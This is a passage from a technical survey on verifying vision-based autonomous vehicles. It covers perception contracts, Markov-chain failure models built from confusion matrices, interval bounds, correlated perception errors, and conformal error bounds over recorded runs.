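*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) built such contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps its lane. A revised version appeared in 2022 as *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues). A network called LaneNet estimates the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading ψ relative to the lane. The controller steers by ψ + arctan(K·d/v), up to a maximum angle, where v is the speed and K is a gain. The car is unsafe when it is more than 2 m from the lane centre, and the contract covers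 offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees.

The safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true at every later step once it is true. Here it requires that a tracking error, such as the length of the vector (d, ψ), never grows from one step to the next. Hsieh and colleagues divide the covered states into cells and build the contract cell by cell:

1. Linear regression on recorded estimates fits a centre A·z + b, where z is the true pair (d, ψ). This captures a consistent bias, such as a network that reads too far left on one side of the lane.
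2. An optimization program finds the estimate closest to this centre that would make the controller break the invariant from some state in the cell. The permitted set is a disc around the centre with a radius just below that distance.
3. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against logical conditions, verifies the actual controller code with the contract in place of the camera. The code computes the arctangent with a different function from the one in the formula, to avoid dividing by zero, so a proof about the formula alone would leave a gap.
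4. The network runs on test images, and the share of its estimates inside the disc measures conformance.

The data therefore determine the disc's centre, and the safety requirement its radius. Correctness holds by construction, and a poor network produces a low share in step 4. The disc's shape is somewhat arbitrary because the distance adds metres and radians. For example, a radius of 0.1 permits an error of 10 cm or of 5.7 degrees.

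Hsieh and colleagues tried 40, 80 and 160 cells, each of which took roughly 7 to 10 seconds to compute. They used at least 300 images per cell, rendered on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With 160 cells, several cells had more than 90 percent of estimates inside the disc. Smaller cells help because a straight line fits the network's bias better over a short range, and because one awkward state shrinks the disc only for a small neighbourhood. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the share of estimates inside the disc.

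Near the lane centre, the shares were close to zero. When the tracking error is almost zero, nearly any misreading makes it grow, so the disc shrinks to almost nothing. These weak cells formed a band along the centre line when the tracking error was |d| alone, and a spot around the centred, aligned state when it was the vector length. This supports Hsieh and colleagues' view that the strict invariant causes the problem. They add that it matters little, because a centred car is in no danger. That is fair about the car, but the proof still has a gap near the centre, where a working controller keeps the car most of the time.

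Their other case is a small farm robot that drives between crop rows, using a different network and a simulated camera. It hits the plants if it strays more than 22.8 cm from the middle, and its network becomes unreliable at headings beyond 30 degrees. The test images came from five kinds of field (three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco), and the divisions had 25, 100 and 400 cells. As before, the cells around the centred state were weak, and finer divisions had better shares. Two corners of the covered region, close to where the invariant fails, also had weak spots.

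Hsieh and colleagues bound the true share in each cell with Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent samples and a chance δ of being wrong, the true share is at least the measured share minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 300 images and 90 percent confidence, the margin is 0.062. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so with 160 cells, up to 16 bounds could be expected to fail. For all 160 bounds to hold at once with 90 percent confidence, the margin would have to be 0.111. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe.

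### Contracts as logical formulas

A disc allows the same error in every direction, though an error may be harmless in one direction and dangerous in another. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses a learning program to find the shape. The contract is a logical formula over the true values and the estimates, and it must imply that acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. The program first runs the network on a finite set of images with known true values. A decision-tree learner then proposes a formula that admits every resulting pair of true value and estimate. A verification engine checks whether the formula preserves the invariant and, if not, returns a counterexample for the next attempt.

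One contract they obtained for a region of the lane-keeping problem reads:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132

The true offset and heading are y and θ, and their estimates are d and ψ. In the lane model of Hsieh and colleagues, θ and ψ have opposite signs, so θ + ψ is the heading error. If the same convention applies here, the last clause limits this error to 7.6 degrees in one direction. Astorga and colleagues use the example to argue that people could not write such contracts by hand, although they can read them.

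Relaxing the invariant also fixes the problem at the lane centre. The original invariant requires the car to move towards the centre line at every step, but even an excellent network will sometimes misjudge which side of the line a nearly centred car is on. The relaxed version requires progress only when the car is far enough from the centre, and with it the learner could find a contract.

The method works only where every recorded estimate preserves the invariant, because a valid contract cannot admit an estimate that breaks it. Astorga and colleagues therefore look for contracts in regions where the system already seems to work safely. Their safety theorem also assumes that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings includes everything the real ones can do, such as skidding on a wet road. If the model leaves out such behaviour, the theorem does not guarantee safety, even if perception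 always satisfies the contract.

### Removing the conditions that break the proof

Both of these methods fix the range of lighting and roads in advance. DaRePC, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, searches for the range in which a proof succeeds. It also takes the size of the permitted set from the data instead of from the safety requirement. Its steps are:

1. Sample states and environments, run the perception software, and fit a centre by regression. Fit a radius by quantile regression, which finds a function that a chosen share of the errors stays below.
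2. Compute the reachable set with this contract in place. If it stays within the requirement, return the contract and the environments it covers.
3. If the reachable set lies wholly outside the requirement at some time, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
4. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states, drop environments with large errors while keeping one nominal environment, and fit again.

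By Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples to keep the measured conformance within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ.

In the landing case, an aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends along a 3-degree slope. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and attitude from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of rectangles that shrink towards the runway. In the other case, a drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the laboratory, and a particle filter estimates its position by comparing camera images with predicted ones.

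| | Landing aircraft | Drone through gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Samples needed | About 34,000 (40,000 used) | 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs in the kept conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
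| Runs in the removed conditions that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For the aircraft, the algorithm kept an irregular set of conditions. It removed most very dim and very bright settings, as well as a patch with nearly normal ambient light and the sun 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, where glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. It kept the same sun position when the ambient light was much dimmer, because the sun made up for the missing light. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulated runs from that counterexample broke the requirement.

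The conformance figures have two weaknesses. First, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract and measures conformance on the same samples. The stated confidence therefore does not strictly follow, although the effect is probably small with 40,000 samples and a simple regression, and the figures along simulated runs come from new data. Second, the drone's particle filter uses information from earlier images, so its estimate depends on the path as well as on the current state and the light. Li and colleagues address this by sampling along the planned path, which makes the drone's figure specific to that path.

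A follow-up paper, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), replaces the invariant with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks along every trajectory. The function must shrink for every estimate that the contract permits, which shows that the system converges as well as staying within limits. The paper applies this method to automated landing with Google Earth images as well as rendered ones, a modest step beyond pure simulation.

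### From frames to whole runs

Testers check conformance frame by frame, but safety concerns a whole run. If a tester draws 3,000 independent frames and every estimate lies inside the contract, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of frames violate it. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of drawing 3,000 frames without a violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent at p = 0.000998. In general, n samples without a violation give an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate at this confidence.

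A run of 90 frames lasts 4.5 seconds for the braking car and a minute and a half for the taxiing aircraft. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability of a violation somewhere in the run is at most 90 × 0.1 percent = 9 percent. This holds even if violations in neighbouring frames depend on each other, which the frame test cannot detect. The probability would be 8.6 percent if violations were independent and 0.1 percent if every run that violates the contract did so in all 90 frames.

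Using this route to show that at most 0.1 percent of runs contain a violation would take about 270,000 clean frames. That many frames make up 3,000 complete runs, which would support the 0.1 percent figure directly if they were all clean. In this calculation, sampling single frames therefore does not reduce the number of frames needed, but it lets testers choose the states, including some that the vehicle seldom visits.

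The drawback of that freedom is that the 9 percent applies only if the sampled frames resemble those of real runs. Hsieh and colleagues sample states uniformly, so each of their 160 cells gets 1/160 of the frames. A car that spends half its time in one cell is there 80 times as often as in the test. If all the violations were in that cell, a violation rate of 0.1 percent in the test would become 8 percent on the road.

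In DaRePC's 30 simulated landings, about 410 of 30,000 frames fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per run. The inductive proof no longer covers a run after the first such frame. Yet only one run left the computed reachable set, and none violated the requirement. The proof must hold for the worst possible sequence of permitted estimates, but real errors rarely line up that badly, so the vehicle can usually tolerate an occasional bad reading. The direct evidence for these runs therefore comes from the simulations. Thirty runs without a violation give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 9.5 percent of such runs would violate the requirement.

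### Average conformance and the tester's target

DaRePC reports conformance averaged over the sampled states and environments. An average of 92.4 percent could include near-perfect estimates along most of the approach and useless ones just before touchdown, where the permitted rectangles are smallest. Per-state conformance would require a high share of conforming estimates at every position. Hsieh and colleagues come closer to this by computing a share for each cell, which revealed weak cells at the lane centre that an overall average would have hidden.

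Testing each cell becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The lane-keeping car needs 48,000 test images, 300 for each of its 160 cells. Dividing each of the aircraft's six variables into ten intervals would give a million cells and require 300 million images, and doing the same for the drone's twelve variables would give a million times more cells. Even then, the samples would not prove anything about the states between them without an assumption about how fast errors can change, such as the one Dean and colleagues used. Conformal bounds avoid some of these problems by ranking errors from whole runs, but they too hold on average over a source of data. Li and colleagues list changes in that source as a limitation of their guarantee.

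Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance, but argue that a contract gives testers a precise target, which perception networks otherwise lack. A search program can look for images that break the contract, and a car on a test track with position sensors can compare each estimate with the truth. The landing case supports their argument. A tester who counted only failures would have learned very little from the 30 safe runs, but 410 frames violated the contract and could be examined. Most of those frames were harmless, so a violation is a reason to look more closely, not a failure in itself.

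They also claim, for monitoring, that an estimate that satisfies the contract is safe in every state the contract covers, including other speeds and slippery roads, so a test drive on a dry road gives evidence about wet ones. This works for variables that change how the car moves but not what the camera sees. A wet road affects both, since reflections can change the estimate.

### Inverse contracts

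A moving vehicle cannot evaluate M(x) because its true state x is unknown. An inverse contract instead maps an estimate to a set that should contain the true state. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests the idea on a real quadcopter landing on a pad. Standard software estimates the pad's position from a printed marker in the camera image. A small neural network takes this estimate and the quadcopter's own state and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalizes ellipsoids that miss the true position and also large ones, because an ellipsoid as big as the room would always contain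 the pad but would be useless for landing. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm, and otherwise flies to a new point and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while a version that treated each estimate as exact succeeded in 1 of 10.

The perception error came mainly from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay by enlarging the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, the share of the contract's ellipsoids that did not contain the true position rose from 0.19 to 11.05 percent.

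They also prove a bound on the miss rate, but it is probably too loose to be informative for their network and sample size, so the test flights are better evidence. One of its terms is 12 · (L/α) · √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters, N the number of samples, α a training constant and L the rate at which the network's score can change with its parameters. Their layer sizes give about 10,900 parameters, and they had 5,000 samples, so the term is about 18 · L/α. This exceeds 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability, unless L is less than about α/18.

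An inverse contract also depends on how often each true state occurs, unlike a bound on errors at a given state. If the training flights seldom pass low over the pad, the ellipsoid for an estimate of a low position may be centred too high, because most such estimates in training were misreadings of higher positions.

### Correcting perception at run time

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) uses an inverse contract to protect an existing car controller. For an estimate y, the method takes the preimage of the contract, which is the set of all states x with y in M(x). If the network conforms to the contract, this set contains the true state. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest state of the set. For example, a car following another one brakes as if the gap were the shortest one consistent with the estimate.

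They prove that the corrected system keeps its safety invariant, given conformance and a suitable measure of risk. Under that measure, any action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every less risky state. Braking meets this condition, but steering does not if risk is measured as distance from the lane centre. A hard left turn is safe for a car at the right edge of its lane but unsafe for one near the left edge, even if the second car is slightly closer to the centre and so counts as less risky. This matters in practice only when the preimage is wide enough to include both positions, which is most likely in the bad weather that the correction is meant for.

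To learn the preimage, Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true state and estimate in the simulator CARLA and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. The network's weights are random, so each run gives a different answer, and repeated runs give a set of possible states. On test data, this set contained the true state in 91.2 percent of cases.

Miao and colleagues then tried 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car finished all of them safely. With the camera networks (LaneNet and YOLOv8, a 2023 object detector), it did so only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these runs took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception. They trace the 12 remaining failures to preimages that did not contain the true state, so the theorem did not apply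 to them.

Of the 15 unsafe scenarios for each steering controller, the correction failed to recover nine with pure pursuit, three with the type of control law that Hsieh and colleagues verified, and none with a simpler geometric law. All three controllers used the same camera networks and the same learned preimage, so a conformance figure measured for the perception software alone would not have predicted which controllers the correction could protect.

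## Counted perception errors and probabilistic model checking

A perception contract specifies which estimates are permitted, and the proof assumes the worst permitted estimate at every step. The test data used to validate the contract also show how often each misreading occurs. Some groups treat these frequencies as probabilities and compute the chance that the vehicle fails within a given time.

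### From test images to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix is a table of counts, with a row for each true class, a column for each class that the network reports, and in each cell the number of test images with that combination. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such matrices for Boeing's TaxiNet from 11,108 labelled images that the company supplied. The network outputs numbers, so they first divided the outputs into classes. Crosstrack position, from −8 to 8 m, has five classes of 3.2 m each, and heading, from −35 to 35 degrees, has three classes of about 23 degrees each. The heading matrix is:

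| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a random perception model α. For an aircraft pointing straight, α outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. A second matrix does the same for position. The two matrices replace the camera and the network, and their size depends on the number of classes, not on the number of pixels or weights.

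Păsăreanu and colleagues also reduced the controller and the aircraft's motion to classes. The controller turns left, turns right or goes straight to correct the reported heading and offset from the centre. Turning left or right from a straight heading moves the aircraft one position class to that side. Turning left from a left heading takes the heading past 35 degrees, which counts as a failure, as does moving beyond the outermost position class.

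The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a finite set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of α(s, y) over all estimates y that make the controller steer from s to s′. For example, a centred aircraft pointing straight turns right if the network reports it as centred but pointing left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if the network reports it as left of centre and not pointing right, which adds 0.010. Perception errors therefore make the aircraft turn right in about 27 percent of its moves from this state.

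### Failure probabilities for the taxiing aircraft

A probabilistic model checker computes failure probabilities from the chain without simulating it. Let Fₖ(s) be the probability of failing within k moves from state s. F₀ is 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. A failure state keeps the value 1, and every other state follows

Fₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · Fₖ(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the transition probability and the sum runs over all next states. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM for two properties, the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway (more than 8 m off centre) and the probability that it ever turns more than 35 degrees. Each run starts centred and straight. A query over 30 time steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

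Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time check that rejects images the network is likely to misread. A tool fitted decision trees to the activations of 160 neurons in the network's last hidden layers, using a separate set of 5,554 images. The trees gave rules, each a list of activation thresholds. The network was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees on every image in that set that met a rule. One rule covered 755 images. In operation, the system takes a new picture whenever an image meets one of the selected rules, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, and they built new matrices from the rest.

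They plot the failure probabilities as curves. Recomputing both chains from their published matrices gives these approximate values:

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns past 35 degrees within 3 moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
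| Turns past 35 degrees within 29 moves | 25% | 13% |

A modest gain in accuracy therefore cuts the early failures by more than half. Over 29 moves, the most common failure comes from misreading a right heading as a left one and turning further right.

Little can be inferred about a real aircraft from the absolute numbers. A controller that can only jump between headings 23 degrees apart overreacts to every misreading, and the chain gives each move a single fixed outcome, although the true outcome depends on where the aircraft is within its class. The errors from this rounding are not guaranteed to make the result pessimistic. The two separate matrices also treat position errors and heading errors as independent, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a simplification, and this may matter a lot. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson,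 Alur and colleagues, 2025) counts position and heading errors jointly and finds a failure probability of at most 31 percent over 40 moves from a mostly centred start. The chain with separate matrices gives about 59 percent over 40 moves.

### Choosing a controller from the counts

The same counts can help design a controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, did this for a mobile robot that may meet another moving robot. At each waypoint, a network predicts from the other robot's relative position and motion whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. The network's inputs are these few quantities, not images, but the method works for any classifier.

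The study used 49,000 test samples and a check that passes a prediction if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. When the path was clear, the network was right 95 percent of the time if the check passed, but only 50 percent of the time if it failed. A controller can therefore trust predictions that pass the check and treat the others with caution. The method builds a Markov chain whose unknowns are the probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. It then searches for values that give at least a 0.9 probability of a collision-free journey and the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. The chain includes the true situation, but the controller's choice may depend only on the prediction and the check result.

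Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. The proof takes the probabilities as given, so it relies on test data that represent the conditions of use. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), presents a method that computes a new controller whenever engineers update the network.

### Intervals in place of point estimates

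A probability computed from counts is an estimate, and the data may contain no examples of a rare error. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard way to quantify the uncertainty from a single count. For k misses in n independent images, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is the miss rate at which the probability of k or more misses is 2.5 percent. The upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses is 2.5 percent.

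If a detector misses an obstacle in 2 of 100 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 0.24 to 7.04 percent. At a true rate of 7.04 percent, the probabilities of zero, one and two misses are 0.07, 0.51 and 1.92 percent, which add up to 2.5 percent. At 0.24 percent, the probability of two or more misses is also 2.5 percent. The point estimate of 2 percent could therefore be too low by a factor of three. With 20 misses in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 3.1 percent.

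The calculation also works when the error count is zero. In the taxiing data, the network never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, and the 95 percent interval for the rate of this error runs from 0 to 0.18 percent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which turns the counts behind a Markov chain into a confidence interval for the final failure probability. FACT could not handle more than three moves within two hours. Even three moves required deleting every transition with a count of zero, which treats those errors as impossible. In a smaller case that FACT could solve with and without these transitions, deleting them barely changed the result.

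An interval Markov model scales better because it keeps the intervals inside the model. It has a finite set of states and, for each state s, action a and next state s′, an interval [l, u] that contains the transition probability. Each interval must either be [0, 0] or have a lower bound above zero, so that the same transitions are possible whichever values apply. At every step, the probabilities may take any values within their intervals that add up to 1. If states have several possible actions, the model is an interval Markov decision process, and the actions can represent whatever the model leaves open, such as the vehicle's position within its cell.

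A model checker then works backwards as before, but picks the least favourable action and the least favourable probabilities in every state. Suppose a miss leads to a state with a crash probability of 0.5, and a detection leads to one with a crash probability of 0.1. If the miss rate lies between 0.24 and 7.04 percent, the crash probability lies between 0.101 and 0.128, and the model checker uses the worst case, 0.128, to compute the previous step.

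### A conservative model of emergency braking

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, used interval Markov decision processes to model a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The perception component reports only whether it detects the obstacle. If it does, the controller chooses no, light or full braking based on the distance and speed. Without a detection, the car does not brake. The car must stay more than 5 m from the obstacle.

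They call an abstract model conservative if its lowest probability of safety is no higher than that of the real system. To build one from recorded pairs of distance and detector output, they proceed as follows:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. If the whole result is to hold with confidence 1 − α and there are m bins, each interval gets confidence 1 − α/m.
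3. Fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data. In each bin, take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values, then lower the bottom of the interval by δ and raise the top by δ.

The confidence in step 2 has to be split across the bins, as it was across the 160 cells of Hsieh and colleagues' lane-keeping contract, because all the intervals must hold at once. With 50 bins and an overall confidence of 95 percent, each interval needs 99.9 percent confidence. For 2 misses in 100 images, the interval for the miss rate then runs from 0.03 to 11.5 percent.

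Step 3 is necessary because step 2 bounds only the average detection probability in a bin. The detector may be more reliable at the near end than at the far end, and the car may spend more time at the far end. If the detection probability varies by no more than δ within the bin, its lowest value is at most δ below the average, so the enlarged interval covers the probability at every distance in the bin.

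To prove the theorem, suppose that every enlarged interval contains the true detection probabilities. The model of the controller and physics already allows every next state that can follow a detection or a miss, so the combined model allows everything the real car does. The real probability of safety therefore lies between the model's minimum and maximum. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α, so these bounds hold with at least that probability.

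The weak point is the assumption about δ, which rests on a fitted curve, not a proof. A logistic curve in one variable either always rises or always falls. If a detector failed in a narrow band of distances, the curve would smooth over those failures and δ would be too small. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

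The first experiment used an artificial detector with a known detection probability of 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))) at a distance of x metres, which is 95 percent at 5 m, 50 percent at 35 m and 18 percent at 50 m. The car started 50 m away at 20 m/s. For every bin width, the model's interval contained the probability of safety measured in simulation. Without the enlargement in step 3, it did so only for very small bins. Point estimates without intervals gave similar results.

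In a 5 m bin around 35 m, the detection probability varies by about 12 percentage points, so the enlargement in step 3 widens the interval by 12 points on each side. If the data are spread evenly across the bin, the average detection probability is near the middle of its range, and half that enlargement would be enough. This fits their result that the model stayed conservative with only 70 percent of the enlargement. Smaller bins need less enlargement but contain fewer images, which widens the intervals from step 2.

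The second experiment used YOLO11, an object detector from 2024, in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 frames in 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away. They then tested the braking system in another 500 runs, again starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95 percent interval of 62 to 70 percent for the true crash probability. The new model's range contained this whole interval for every bin width. The model with point estimates never did, and the version without enlargement did only for small bins. A version that took its intervals directly from the logistic regression had almost matched the truth for the artificial detector, which really is logistic, but it failed for small bins with YOLO11.

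This is good evidence, from complete runs with a real network, that the steps are needed. However, the test system crashes in two out of three runs. A model can be accurate for such a system and still be wrong about one that should crash once in a million runs, and 500 test runs could not reveal the mistake. The test also used the same simulator as the data collection, whereas *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes a step that validates the abstract model on runs from a new environment.

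### Ten misses in a row

All of these models draw a new perception error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from a distribution that does not change over time. In Cleaveland and colleagues' proof, the detector's output is drawn anew at each step, with probabilities that depend on the car's distance.

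Suppose a detector misses the obstacle in 1 percent of frames, and ten misses in a row cause a crash. A car that decides every 0.05 s would then go half a second without braking, or 10 m at 20 m/s. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If they all come from one lasting condition, such as a low sun that hides the obstacle throughout 1 percent of runs, the probability is 1 in 100. A frame-by-frame test measures the same 1 percent miss rate in both cases.

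Probability intervals do not fix this, because the model checker can use the worst probability at each step but still multiplies the probabilities across steps. If the miss rate has an upper limit of 7.04 percent and the checker assumes that value at every step, ten misses in a row still have a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹².

The run-time check for the taxiing aircraft has the same weakness. In the model, each new picture fails the check with probability 0.179, independently of the others, so the probability of ten failures in a row, which makes the system abort, is about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues read this small probability as a sign that the mechanism works. But the system takes the ten pictures from the same place in the same light. If the light causes the first failure, the second picture will probably fail too. In the extreme case, where all ten pictures pass or fail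 together, the system aborts at 18 percent of its decisions.

Correlated frames also make the Clopper–Pearson intervals too narrow, because the formula treats every frame as independent. At constant speed, each of the CARLA runs contributes about nine frames to a 5 m bin, so the bin has about 4,300 frames from 500 runs. If 1 percent of them are misses, the formula gives a 95 percent interval of 0.72 to 1.35 percent. If all nine frames in a run succeed or fail together, the bin has only 500 independent results, and the correct interval for 5 misses in 500 is 0.33 to 2.32 percent. For cases between full independence and full correlation, survey statisticians divide the number of frames by 1 + (k − 1)ρ to get an effective sample size, where k is the number of frames per run and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same run. Every run used the same red Prius, so the 500 runs provide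 only one sample for judging how the detector handles other cars.

A simple repair is to give the model memory by having the detector switch between a working state and a blind state. If blind spells last 20 steps on average and take up 1 percent of the time, the probability of ten misses in a row from a given moment is 0.01 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.6 percent, which is close to the worst case of 1 percent. Testers then have to measure both the miss rate and the average length of the blind spells, and measuring the length requires recorded sequences, not just single images.

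*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had already used an error model with both quantities. In tests where an automated car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, treats sequences of misread frames as the hazard. It requires an explicit formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence by the error rates of single frames. The formula may differ between conditions because rain or snow, for example, can cause several errors in a row.

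Watson and colleagues relax the assumption for the taxiing aircraft by using a separate matrix for each lasting lighting condition. If the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, its failure probability over 40 moves is at most 3.0 percent when the light stays bright and 55.1 percent when it stays dark. If the model instead draws the light anew at every step, in proportion to the images, the figure is 30.7 percent. Comparing the network's heading accuracy in each condition with its accuracy on all images suggests that about 57 percent of the images are dark. If each run kept one kind of light, drawn in that proportion, the average would be at most about 33 percent. Independent draws therefore hardly change the average risk here, but they obscure how nearly all of it comes from dark conditions. For the braking car, which crashes only after an unbroken series of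 misses, assuming independence can understate the risk by many orders of magnitude.

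## Error bounds calibrated on recorded runs

A Markov model of perception has to describe how errors follow one another within a run. Conformal prediction avoids this by giving each recorded run a single score, such as its largest perception error, and predicting only how the next run's score will rank among the recorded ones. Errors within a run can therefore depend on each other in any way, and a perception failure that lasts for half a run counts as one bad run.

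### Ranking the next run among the recorded ones

Suppose an engineer records 19 taxiing runs and notes the largest error in the estimated crosstrack position during each. If the next run comes from the same source, nothing distinguishes it from the other 19, so its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all the runs. The largest of the 19 recorded errors is therefore a bound that the next run has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

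This argument relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Runs picked at random, without repeats, from a fixed archive are also exchangeable, although they are not independent because a run that has been picked cannot be picked again. The frames within a run are not exchangeable, since the 80th frame depends on how the controller steered the aircraft in response to the first 79.

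For N recorded runs and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the score at rank

r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, r is 1,426, so the bound is the 75th largest score. If r comes out as N + 1, the data support no finite bound. This happens whenever N is smaller than 1/α − 1, so a 95 percent bound needs at least 19 runs and a 99.9 percent bound at least 999.

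This argument holds for any network size and any error distribution. A less accurate network gets a larger bound. The argument does assume that the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, although some conformal methods allow a limited difference.

### Average coverage and the coverage of one bound

The 95 percent is an average over random draws of both the recorded runs and the next run. An engineer has only one set of recorded runs, and the bound computed from it may be too small. Let t be the value that 95 percent of all runs stay below. If the 19 runs are independent, they all stay below t with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent, and the bound, which is their largest score, then covers fewer than 95 percent of future runs. It covers fewer than 90 percent with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 14 percent. Other sets of recorded runs give bounds that cover more than 95 percent, which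 brings the average back to 95 percent.

A stricter requirement is calibration-conditional coverage, which means that the bound computed from a particular calibration set covers at least 95 percent of future runs with a stated confidence. If the bound is the largest score from N calibration runs, 0.95ᴺ must be no larger than the accepted risk of drawing a calibration set whose bound falls short of 95 percent coverage. This takes 59 runs for 95 percent confidence and 90 runs for 99 percent. With larger sets, the stricter requirement loosens the bound only slightly. For 1,500 runs and 99 percent confidence, the bound moves from the 75th largest score to about the 56th largest.

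### One bound for ninety steps

A reachable-set computation needs an error bound at every time step, and a run stays inside the computed sets only if all its errors are within their bounds. A 95 percent bound at each of 90 steps is too weak, because if errors at different steps were independent, only about 1 percent of runs would stay within all 90 bounds.

One correction is to divide the failure probability among the steps with the union bound. Each step then gets α = 0.05/90, so the ranking needs at least 1,799 runs to give a finite bound. Even with 2,000 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

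Another method is to score each run by its largest error over all steps. Nineteen runs are then enough, but the bound at every step has to allow for the largest error anywhere in the run. A method that Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann published in 2024 reduces this problem by weighting the steps. Each run's score is then the largest value of wₖ·|vₖ|, where vₖ is the error at step k and wₖ is a weight. If q is the ranked bound on this score, the bound at step k is q/wₖ. Steps where the network usually has larger errors get smaller weights and therefore looser bounds. An optimization program chooses the weights using a separate set of runs.

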